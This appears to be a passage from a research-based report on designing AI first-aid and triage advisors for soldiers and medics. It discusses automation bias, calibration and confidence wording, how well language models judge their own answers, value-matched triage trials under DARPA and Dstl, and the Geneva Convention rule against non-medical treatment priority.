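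*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared the two orders directly. In the main experiment, 316 members of the public chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time and otherwise recommended a second-best or wrong one. Some participants saw the recommendation at once, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. Half of the participants worked against a timer that allowed 60 seconds for each alien and 20 seconds for any revision.

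Without the timer, seeing the advice first made no significant difference. With the timer, people who saw the advice first worked faster and were about as accurate as the other group, but they copied more of the AI's poor recommendations (automation bias). Showing the advice first was therefore the better design when speed mattered.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people and the same puzzles, measured how much longer people take when they must answer before seeing the AI's advice. Under time pressure, they took an average of 56 seconds for each alien when they answered first and 39 seconds when the advice came first. They scored 75 percent when they answered first and 72 percent when the advice came first, too small a difference to rule out chance. People without the AI scored 59 percent. The AI was mediocre and would have scored 70 percent alone, which is partly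 why human judgement compared well with it here.

People who copied the most poor recommendations in the first half of the main experiment also tended to do so in the second half. A short practice session might therefore identify the soldiers most likely to follow an app's bad advice, although the participants were solving puzzles at home, which is very different from treating a casualty.

### Asking for the operator's answer first

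Making people answer before they see the advice is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, a design that interrupts automatic agreement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, such designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three of them failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

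Under the reliance model, having people answer before they see the advice can lower their overall success. In Swaroop and colleagues' smaller experiment, people under time pressure followed 56 percent of poor recommendations when the advice came first and 42 percent when they answered first. If an advisor is right 90 percent of the time, a 14-point fall in *b*, the rate of following bad advice, produces 1.4 more successes in every 100 decisions. A 1.6-point fall in *a*, the rate of following good advice, would cancel that gain. People in a hurry tend to stick to their first answer, so a fall of that size is quite possible.

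Asking for an answer first is even less useful for a novice. If the app asks the rifleman how he would stop the bleeding, he may guess "a bandage", and then it has to talk him out of it. The app should instead ask for an observation, which he can give in a second or two without committing to a treatment.

The table shows when each design is likely to be feasible. The times are estimates, except for the 7 to 10 seconds, which is how long the cadets had to give their first answer about an aircraft.

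| What the advisor does | Time it adds | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the instruction at once | None | Heavy bleeding, CPR and other emergencies with one standard first step |
| Asks for one observation, then instructs | 2 to 5 seconds | When the answer could change the instruction |
| Asks a trained operator for a decision, then gives its own | 7 to 10 seconds for a simple choice, longer for a calculation | Drug doses, ventilator settings, the order of evacuation |
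| Gives reasons for the operator to check | Half a minute or more | Once the casualty is stable |

A medic who is drawing up a drug has usually chosen the dose already, so saying it aloud takes almost no extra effort. The app should work out its own dose without showing it, then ask, "What dose are you giving?" If the doses match, she carries on. If they differ, the app should tell her before she injects anything, and she should check the label and the patient's weight before deciding which dose is wrong. These checks take longer, but she only makes them when at least one of the doses is probably wrong.

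## How an advisor should express confidence

When an app and a medic work out different doses for the same patient, the medic will want to know how sure the app is. A figure such as "90 percent" helps her only if the app is well calibrated.

### The Brier score

Suppose the app makes ten statements at 90 percent confidence, and seven are right. The app looks overconfident, but ten statements are too few to be sure, because a perfectly calibrated app would get seven or fewer right about 7 percent of the time.

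Researchers often use the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is zero. Each of the seven right statements has a gap of 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, and each of the three wrong ones has a gap of 0.9, or 0.81 when squared. The score is therefore (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If the app had stated 70 percent every time, it would have scored 0.21. By this measure, its confident figures were no better than stating 50 percent every time, which would also have scored 0.25.

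An app that states 70 percent every time is calibrated here but gives no clue which three statements are wrong. If it had given 90 percent to the seven right statements and 20 percent to the three wrong ones, it would have scored 0.019. The medic needs the app to distinguish good answers from bad ones as much as she needs its average confidence to be accurate.

### Unsure of the diagnosis, firm about the next step

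An advisor can be confident about what to do without being confident in a diagnosis. Let *p* be the chance that an action is needed, *B* the benefit of acting when it is needed, and *C* the harm of acting when it is not. Compared with doing nothing, acting has an average benefit of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, so acting is better on average when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 9 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 10 percent, so acting is right whenever the chance that it is needed is higher than that. An app that estimates a 30 percent chance should still tell the operator to act, and has no reason to sound hesitant. Call-takers follow the same logic when they tell callers to give chest compressions to people who may not be in cardiac arrest.

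The threshold is much higher for a dangerous action. If loosening a tourniquet has a *B* of 1 and a *C* of 9, the threshold is 90 percent, so an app that is 80 percent sure the wound would stay closed should firmly tell the rifleman to leave the strap alone. The firmness of an instruction should depend on how far the probability is from the threshold, and little on how close it is to 100 percent.

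*B* and *C* are often rough estimates, but this may not matter. If the benefit is between 5 and 20 times the harm, the threshold is between about 5 and 17 percent, and an estimate of 30 percent is above the whole range. Overconfidence may not change the advice either. An app that reports 90 percent when it should report 70 gives the same advice if the threshold is 10 percent, but the wrong advice if it is 80. Developers should therefore check calibration most carefully near the thresholds for risky treatments.

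Several diagnoses can also call for the same action. If the rifleman's comrade turns pale and confused, the app may be unable to determine whether the cause is blood loss or cold, but it can still tell the rifleman to check the strap and wrap his comrade in a blanket. The formula leaves out a third option, asking for a quick check first.

### Numbers, words, colors and tone of voice

Numbers are precise, but *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reviews research finding that even experts often misinterpret them. In the field, "seventy" also sounds like "seventeen" over a bad link, and a medic who hears "ninety" may take it for a heart rate.

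Words are easier to say than numbers, but their meanings vary more. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42 percent. When two events are equally common, people also take the same word to mean a higher probability for the more serious one. A rifleman who hears that his friend will "possibly" lose a leg may therefore assume a higher probability than the app estimated.

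Intelligence agencies have struggled for decades with how to express confidence. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the analyst Sherman Kent describes a briefer who said "almost certainly" to mean about 90 percent likely. According to a later CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main report series in January 1976. The National Intelligence University notes that the badly mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs used confidence language without explaining it. Congress later required reviews of how well such reports express uncertainty.

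ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, now gives analysts a fixed scale for expressing likelihood.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
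| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, Kent's 90 percent is "very likely" rather than "almost certain", so a fixed scale helps only readers who know which one the writer is using. Writers also have to use it, and a former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used it.

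A field advisor could manage with fewer terms. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people understand "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" similarly enough to use them as a standard scale. But interpretations of "possible" vary widely, which is a good reason to drop it. People also interpret negative wording less precisely, so "likely to bleed again" is better than "unlikely to hold".

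ODNI also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because the likelihood concerns the event and the confidence level concerns the evidence. An app might give a 50 percent chance of a hidden wound because the signs are evenly balanced, or because it has almost no information. In the second case, a quick look could show whether there is a wound, and the app should prompt the user to take one.

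Ordinary hedges are less predictable than a fixed scale because two similar phrases can differ in effect more than most speakers would intend. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after different openings. They relied on it 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent after "I am certain it's".

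Colors are quick to read, and the Swedish dispatch software used red and orange to show its confidence level. But colors suit a dispatcher at a desk better than a soldier who has to hide the light of a screen. They can also be ambiguous, since red may mean "very sure" or "very dangerous". Tone of voice can be ambiguous too, because an urgent voice could mean high confidence or little time. The advisor should probably use tone only for urgency and state its confidence in words.

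### How well language models judge their own answers

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts the models could not have known. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. One volunteer is a thin basis for comparing models with people, but the gap between the models is large. Flash-Lite was also one of the newer ones, so a developer can't assume that a recent model is well calibrated.

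A model's calibration can also change completely from one task to another. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) gave models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry problems it expected to solve, then try them.

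| Study | Model and task | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | GPT-5, medical questions | 81% | 83% |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | GPT-4o, medical questions | 91% | 78% |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | Mistral-7B, medical questions | 99% | 50% |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | GPT-5, right option replaced by "insufficient information" | 69% | 19% |
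| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open mathematical problems | 62% | 10% |

GPT-5 was close to calibrated on ordinary exam questions. When the researchers removed the right option, it still chose one of the wrong ones 81 percent of the time. The test is a little unfair, because the questions still contained enough information to work out the diagnosis, so "insufficient information" was not quite true. But its average confidence of 69 percent was far too high for a list with no right diagnosis. An app that considers only the injuries the rifleman has mentioned could make the same mistake.

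Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that clinical details might be missing. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's confidence by only about one point. No details were missing, so ignoring the warning did no harm here, but the result gives little reason to think that telling a model to be careful will lower the confidence it states.

Advanced mathematics is very different from first aid, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had chosen only problems it rated at 50 percent or more, which makes overconfidence more likely. Its ratings were still useful, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher and 5 of the other 70. A developer can partly correct overconfidence by testing the model on cases with known answers. If its "90 percent" answers are right 70 percent of the time, the software can report 70 percent instead. This works only if the test cases resemble real ones,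 and it doesn't help if the model gives the same figure for every answer.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters usually state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. This is a problem for phones that have to work without a network, because models of this size suit offline devices better than the largest models do. The probabilities that a model computes as it writes are a better guide to whether it is right, and a developer who runs the model on the phone can read them directly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct, which may partly explain the difference.

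Even when a model has an accurate probability, it may choose the wrong words for it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models, most of them small, described simulated predictions with phrases such as "very likely". Each model usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but its phrases often did not rank the predictions in order of probability. The models were even worse at describing how certain a prediction was, and giving them the key statistics did not solve the problem. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often use "possible" to express much higher confidence than people do. It is safer for ordinary software to convert the probability into a phrase from a fixed table, and for the language model to keep that phrase unchanged.

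A fixed rule would also help with anxious users. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models explain probabilities less often when the situation is severe or the user sounds anxious. The rifleman would be in a severe situation and would sound anxious.

### How people read an AI's confidence

People judge an answer partly by how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right from its explanation alone. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time, but the participants' confidence was higher for it only about 59 or 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Longer explanations made participants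 more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The participants' estimates improved when the researchers considered only cases in which the wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence. Their own answers did not improve, because they usually knew too little to find better ones. The models are now old, but this limitation comes from people's lack of knowledge. If the app correctly tells the rifleman that it is unsure which drug to give, he still doesn't know which one to give.

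Explanations don't reliably help either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37 percent of hard questions correctly on their own and 50 percent after they saw an AI's answer. When the AI added an explanation, they were more confident, but their accuracy was 49 percent. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations increased people's reliance on the AI mostly when it was wrong. An advisor should therefore keep its reasons short.

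Kim and colleagues tested whether hedges reduce overreliance. In their experiment, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but".

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | – |
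| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 74% |
| Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | – |

Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person hedges clearly helped, but people without AI did just as well. Everyone could search the internet.

The researchers had also placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not show which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people were right 3 points less often on hedged questions when the AI was right, and 8.4 points more often when it was wrong. If those differences held for a better AI, random hedging would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74 percent of the time. The estimates are noisy, but like the reliance model, they suggest that general caution is harmful when most advice is good. Hedging only doubtful answers should work better.

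Other results are less favorable to hedging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. In another study it describes, people deciding whether to accept an AI's answers relied more on how accurate they had seen it be than on its stated confidence. A medic who has watched the app fail twice may ignore its next "very likely", even if the underlying probability estimate is sound.

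### What happens to confidence when AI relays a message

The level of confidence an advisor expresses can also change as its message is relayed to the operator. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts along chains of 100 AI agents, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. Ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners began with assertiveness scores from 2.4 to 7.2 out of 10, and all drifted toward about 4.4.

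In another test, the agents relayed a news article, which shrank from 195 words to about 50. About half of the hedged statements were lost at each step, and percentages also disappeared quickly, but the name of the city always remained. People in the experiments rated relayed texts as more credible than the originals, even though the relayed texts had lost information.

All the agents ran on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and nobody had told them to preserve uncertainty. A medical system would have far fewer than 100 steps, but hedges disappear so fast that two or three steps are enough to cause trouble. Suppose one agent reports that a casualty "may" be allergic to penicillin, a second summarizes the case and a third advises the medic. The medic may hear that the casualty is allergic, or hear nothing about an allergy. The drift toward the middle could also turn "Stop, don't loosen the strap"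 into a mild suggestion to leave it in place.

The developer should store confidence in a separate record for each estimate, not in the prose. The record can include the probability, the evidence, the time and the name of the agent that made the estimate, and software can copy it unchanged from one agent to the next. Without the name, one estimate repeated by two agents can look like two independent opinions. Urgent warnings should reach the operator in their original words.

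### Whether to tell a stressed operator

Some people think an advisor should always disclose its uncertainty. An operator who may have to answer for the result is entitled to know when the advice is doubtful, and she may be able to resolve the doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested medical answers from an AI with the uncertain words marked. Some people used the marks to decide what to check, though others did not understand where the uncertainty values came from. An advisor that hides its doubts will also lose trust when one of its confident statements proves wrong.

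Others would not mention uncertainty to an operator who is already struggling. Scottish callers who worried about doing harm took about twice as long to start CPR, and a call-taker who adds "I'm not certain he needs this" could easily create that worry. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw the uncertainty in a forecast felt less confident in their decisions. Their confidence had no significant relation to how well they did, so the loss may have been harmless in desk work, but it may cause delay when someone is treating a casualty.

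An advisor should mention a doubt if it could change what the operator does, preferably by asking the operator to check something specific. If every plausible answer leads to the same action, the advisor can wait to raise the doubt until the action is finished, and can record it for whoever treats the casualty next.

The app can leave out a doubt without denying it. It can say "Tighten the strap" without mentioning a probability, but it should not promise that the strap will save the man's life. If the rifleman asks whether the app is sure, it has to answer honestly: "No, but this is his best chance. Keep turning."

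Suppose that an hour later the thigh is dry but the comrade's pulse is climbing, and the app puts the chance of a wound nobody has found at 70 percent. That is "likely" on the intelligence analysts' scale. Since a search takes only seconds, the app would give the instruction just as firmly at 20 percent. It should start with the action, so that the rifleman can begin while he listens to the rest. After the confidence and the reason, it should name the sign that would change the plan, much as ODNI asks analysts to name developments that would alter their judgements:

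"Feel under his back and around his other leg, and check your hand for blood. He's likely bleeding somewhere we haven't found. His thigh is dry, but his pulse has gone from 95 to 125. If blood comes through at the thigh, stop searching and tighten the strap."

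## Whose priorities the advisor should follow when no choice is clearly right

An advisor can estimate every outcome accurately and still have no obvious recommendation. Suppose an explosion has hit two vehicles. A medic has pulled a soldier from the first and sealed his chest wound, and he is breathing. The second vehicle is a hundred meters away in the smoke, and nobody in it answers the radio. The medic can stay with her patient, who may suddenly get worse, or leave him for ten minutes to look for other survivors.

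Competent people disagree about choices like this. Some of the physicians in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* described the goal of triage as getting the most benefit from limited resources, while others also wanted to put the most urgent patients first. Several thought that no checklist could cover every part of the decision.

### Why accuracy is not enough

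Suppose the app estimates that the soldier has a 95 percent chance of surviving if the medic stays and a 75 percent chance if she leaves, and that a search has a 25 percent chance of saving one other person. On average, searching would lose 0.20 lives and save 0.25, so a medic who wants to save as many people as possible should go. Another medic may accept all these figures and stay, because she thinks she owes more to a man already in her care than to someone who may not be there. Better sensors could improve the estimates, but she would still have to decide how much that duty should count.

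Some disagreements that seem moral are about facts. If a drone showed three people moving in the second vehicle, both medics would probably go to it. So it makes sense for the app to share what it knows before anyone argues about principles.

Any recommendation involves priorities, and if an army doesn't choose an app's priorities, the app will follow the model's. The threshold for acting depends on how bad each kind of error is, which is partly a value judgement, so a model's threshold reveals its priorities. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) inferred the priorities of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models by comparing each model's decisions with its stated probabilities across 1,248 versions of triage cases. All the models leaned toward avoiding missed emergencies, but how strongly they did so varied a lot, and clinicians could not easily predict it.

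### How In the Moment works

DARPA's In the Moment program tries to give an AI the priorities of a particular person. The program deals with decisions that have no correct answer and on which trusted experts disagree, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such a decision to an algorithm, which goes further than taking its advice. The software contractor Kitware writes in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the program's second phase, which began in April 2025, is about delegating to an AI with no human checking its decisions.

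Researchers first choose attributes on which people differ. The table lists the four used in the latest American tests, as McVay, de Visser and colleagues define them in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Attribute | What it measures | What a high scorer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation affects priority | Treat the victim of an attack before the attacker |
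| Affiliation focus | How much a patient's closeness to the medic's own unit affects priority | Treat a comrade before a stranger |
| Personal safety | How much the medic puts her own safety first | Wait until the shooting stops |
| Search or stay | How much the medic prefers finding more patients to treating the present one | Go to the second vehicle |

Next, the person works through short scenarios, each with a hard choice designed to reveal one attribute. In earlier trials described in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025), the researchers turned the answers into a probability distribution instead of a single score, because people don't choose the same way every time. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions, but used about 12 per attribute in one trial and six per scenario in the next.

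Developers then make an AI decide in line with the profile, most simply by describing the attribute in the model's prompt. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The ordinary model treats the thief first, but when the prompt emphasizes moral desert, it treats the other person first and gives "moral merit" as the reason.

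The fourth step is to score how closely the AI's choices match the person's. Cohn and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 when they don't overlap at all. If *P* describes the person, *Q* the AI and *M* the average of the two, the divergence is *H*(*M*) − [*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)]/2, where *H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. In a simplified case with only two options, suppose a medic searches 80 percent of the time. The divergence is about 0.03 if the AI searches 60 percent of the time and about 0.28 if it searches 20 percent of the time.

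Finally, the person reads decisions by several unnamed decision-makers, rates how much they can be trusted and considers whether to delegate to them. In the trials Cohn and colleagues describe, participants didn't know the scores or whether each decision-maker was a human or an AI.

### What the American and British trials found

Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, and found that a closer match did not significantly predict trust. They then made the scenarios clearer and ran another trial with two attributes, the wish to save as many lives as possible and concern for patients' later quality of life. Matching predicted trust and delegation only for the first attribute. When the researchers recalculated the scores with a new method, matching was predictive for both. The new method may well be better, but they developed it after seeing the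 weak result, so the quality-of-life finding needs a fresh trial.

The 2026 results are stronger. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. The closer an AI's decisions were to a participant's own, the more the participant trusted it. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so matching accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between the matched system and a baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time.

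These figures are compatible. For example, a skeptic might rate trust in the baseline system 2 out of 5 and in the matched system 2.5, while an enthusiast rates them 4 and 4.5. Both prefer the matched system, but matching explains only about 6 percent of the variation in the four ratings, because most of it comes from the difference between the two people. A forced choice reveals a consistent preference, even a slight one, but it can't show whether anyone would have liked to make the decision themselves.

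Many people refuse an AI advisor when they have the option. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisors for everyday dilemmas, all built around each person's own values. Participants rejected all three 12 percent of the time when choosing an advisor to consult on a new task, and 38 percent of the time when the AI would act on their behalf. Choosing between a promotion and time with one's children is very different from triage, but the result suggests that the 85 percent overstates how willing medics would be to hand over a decision.

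McVay and colleagues also report that people's answers to the written scenarios predicted what they did in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This is some evidence that the questionnaire measures more than how people answer written questions, though the slides don't give the size of these effects.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers measured each medic's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. These priorities included merit and affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life patients could expect. The medics then reviewed the decisions of an AI presented as a medic, whose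 priorities either matched theirs or did not. They decided whether they would delegate to it before the organizers told them it was an AI.

Hiding this kept the medics' opinions of AI from affecting their answers. It also means the trials can show whether people delegate to someone who shares their priorities, but not whether they would delegate to something they knew was a machine. Dstl does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

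### The case for a matched advisor

When an operator has the right to make a decision and must answer for it, an advisor that shares her priorities helps her do what she would have done with more time and a clearer head. A medic who believes in staying with her patient gains little from an app that keeps telling her to leave and search, and she may stop listening to its other advice. Matching each operator's priorities also preserves some variety in how operators decide. If every medic in an army relied on one model's default priorities, a questionable default would affect thousands of casualties.

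The rifleman, by contrast, has probably never thought about triage and has no settled priorities for his app to match. The app could follow an experienced medic instead. Dstl suggests that such a medic's principles could guide other practitioners, so that they can treat larger groups of casualties faster. But someone has to choose the medic, and an officer who does so is setting policy for every casualty the app affects. Debating that policy openly would be more honest than presenting it as one respected person's style.

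### Objections to matching

The trials measured trust and delegation, not patient care. No patients were treated, and the scenarios were designed to have no correct answers, so a high score shows only that the AI resembles the person judging it. People may also have poor reasons for trusting an AI that matches them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, had 263 civilians with no medical training judge an AI's triage decisions. Participants trusted the AI more when it made the same choice they had, although they had little basis for knowing whether either choice was good. Explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the AI.

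An advisor that shares all of the operator's priorities is also less likely to notice when those priorities are leading her astray. She may hear the same comfortable agreement she would get from a sycophantic advisor, even though this one doesn't abandon its view under pressure. Park and colleagues found that people don't necessarily want this from an advisor. People most often chose to ask an advisor that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision, picking it 40 percent of the time and preferring it to one that agreed with them completely.

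Shared priorities can't make up for poor medical judgement. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that trusting an AI with every kind of problem would require its values to be almost identical to the user's, but that delegating one kind of decision can be sensible even if their values differ considerably, provided the AI is accurate enough. A medic might do better with an app that weighs lives a little differently but reliably detects internal bleeding than with one that matches her priorities and misses it.

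The most serious objection to matching the app to its user's priorities is that some priorities are biases. A medic may favor her own unit without noticing, and a matched app would treat this as a preference to follow. It might even make the bias more consistent by applying it in cases where she would have reconsidered.

### The Geneva rule

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated (Centre for International Law, *1949 Geneva Convention I*, 1949). The rule protects enemy soldiers as well as friendly ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise states that priority can be justified by medical reasons but not by nationality.

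Two of the four American attributes conflict with this rule, because neither being in the medic's own unit nor being innocent of the attack is a medical reason to treat someone first. Dstl asked about affiliation when the injuries are comparable, so loyalty would only break ties, but a medic can do that by treating whoever is nearest. The other two attributes are easier to defend, because a medic who takes cover or looks for more casualties isn't ranking patients by who they are.

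A developer building an advisor for real operations should leave affiliation and merit out of the profile, however strongly they predict trust. Knowing how much medics differ is still useful, and DARPA can study affiliation focus without wanting a deployed system to act on it.

Doctors seem to accept the principle, though it can be hard to follow. Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026) interviewed 14 military and 12 civilian physicians in Germany for *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, and all of them rejected social criteria for triage. One military physician described the particular strain of treating someone who wears the same uniform and recently shared a meal with you. An app without such loyalties could help a medic here by reminding her which casualty is in greater danger.

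### Following the protocol, following the commander or leaving the choice open

An advisor could follow the institution's protocol instead of any one person's priorities. One such protocol is START, a triage system common in the United States. *A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness* explains that START sorts patients by their ability to walk, breathing, circulation and response to simple commands. Each patient then goes into one of four categories: immediate, delayed, minor or deceased. Everyone can read such a rule beforehand and object to it, which is much harder with a profile inferred from one medic's answers. But the rule doesn't rank two patients in the "immediate" category, and it can't sort people nobody has found yet.

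An institution's policy can also be hard to defend when treating an individual patient. *Clinical Partnering* (Bricknell, 2026) discusses a case based on a news report from Afghanistan. Coalition policy was normally to send wounded local police to a local military hospital, even though the coalition's own hospital was better. A helicopter crew broke the policy and took a patient to the coalition hospital. Bricknell, a former head of the British military medical services, argues that the policy can be ethical even if individual patients do worse, because local doctors need patients in order to improve. He wants the reasons written down, perhaps with an outside ethical review, and wants staff to have authority to divert a patient in an extreme case. An app that follows a policy should allow a similar exception and be able to explain the policy to a medic who thinks it is wrong.

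Following the commander makes sense for the tactical part of the decision. All the military physicians Seelig and colleagues interviewed put self-protection first in combat and held that the tactical situation comes before any medical action. A platoon leader may know that the ground between the two vehicles is mined, or that the unit has to leave in five minutes. Under mission command, he might then leave the rest to the medic. He has no comparable claim to decide which patient matters more, and the Geneva rule forbids him to put his own men first for non-medical reasons.

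This kind of pressure does occur. *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel* quotes a doctor who had 25 consultation coupons for a crowd of several hundred people. A nurse insisted on taking local soldiers as patients, while the doctor could see 30 dying children. An app that only obeyed whoever was in charge would not have helped.

The remaining option is to describe the trade-off and let the operator choose. This respects her judgement, and the app doesn't have to guess her values. She may also have a reason that no questionnaire would reveal. *VITAL* (2025) tests how well models present a range of views on health questions where people's values differ, and found that simple prompting worked better than a more elaborate method using several models. But choosing takes time. A medic can weigh two options in a few seconds, but the rifleman may freeze, and even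 the order in which he hears them could sway him.

These approaches can be combined if each governs a different part of the decision. The law rules out some priorities, the commander decides what is tactically possible, and the protocol settles the cases it covers. In cases the protocol doesn't cover, a trained medic should choose, and a novice should get a default that medical leaders have debated and published in advance. Developers would still need to check that the model applies the default. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* found that Claude models shifted in the right direction when told to change their priorities, but usually not as far as instructed.

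The app could briefly state the trade-off to the medic beside the first vehicle: "He's stable now, but he could get worse while you're away. There may be people alive in the second vehicle. The platoon leader says the route is clear. Stay or search?" If she chooses to search, the app should help her at once, starting with how to position her patient before she leaves and who could watch his breathing.

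## Training advisors and operators to work together

The app beside the first vehicle has to state a trade-off in a few words, stop talking, and then help carry out a choice it might not have recommended. Developers have good methods for teaching a language model medical facts, but these methods teach it very little about when to speak, insist or give way.

### Why medical knowledge is not enough

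Developers usually teach a model content in two ways. With *retrieval*, software searches a library of approved guidelines for passages that match the operator's words and adds them to the model's prompt. A medical committee can then change the advice by changing the library, without retraining the model. With *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on questions paired with experts' answers, which makes it more likely to answer as the experts did. This works well for habits such as giving one step at a time, but correcting an outdated fact may require training the model again.

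Both methods usually start from a question. A rifleman who has fastened the strap over a full pocket doesn't ask, because he doesn't know anything is wrong. The examples also tend to stop at the expert's answer, so they don't show the model what a good expert does when the operator refuses, or when it's best to say nothing.

One remedy is to have the advisor speak at a fixed trigger, like the error threshold in the McGill trials. This suits a simulator that measures every movement of the instruments, but an app doesn't measure the rifleman's hands that way. The alternative is to record people who are good at guiding others and train a model to speak at the moments they did.

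### Recordings of human instructors

*HoloAssist* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early collection of this kind from Microsoft and ETH Zurich, with 166 hours of video from 350 pairs of people. In each pair, one person wore a headset and did a practical job, such as assembling furniture or setting up a printer, while the other watched the headset's video on a laptop and gave spoken advice. Annotators labeled each small action as correct or mistaken, and each remark by its purpose, such as correcting a mistake, confirming an action or giving the next instruction.

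Instructors interrupted critical mistakes within five seconds but often let the person notice less serious ones. They quickly corrected a misplaced tray, which can hold up the rest of the job, but took longer to mention a dropped screw. A model that learned this distinction would keep quiet while the rifleman fumbled with the buckle and speak at once if he put the strap below the wound.

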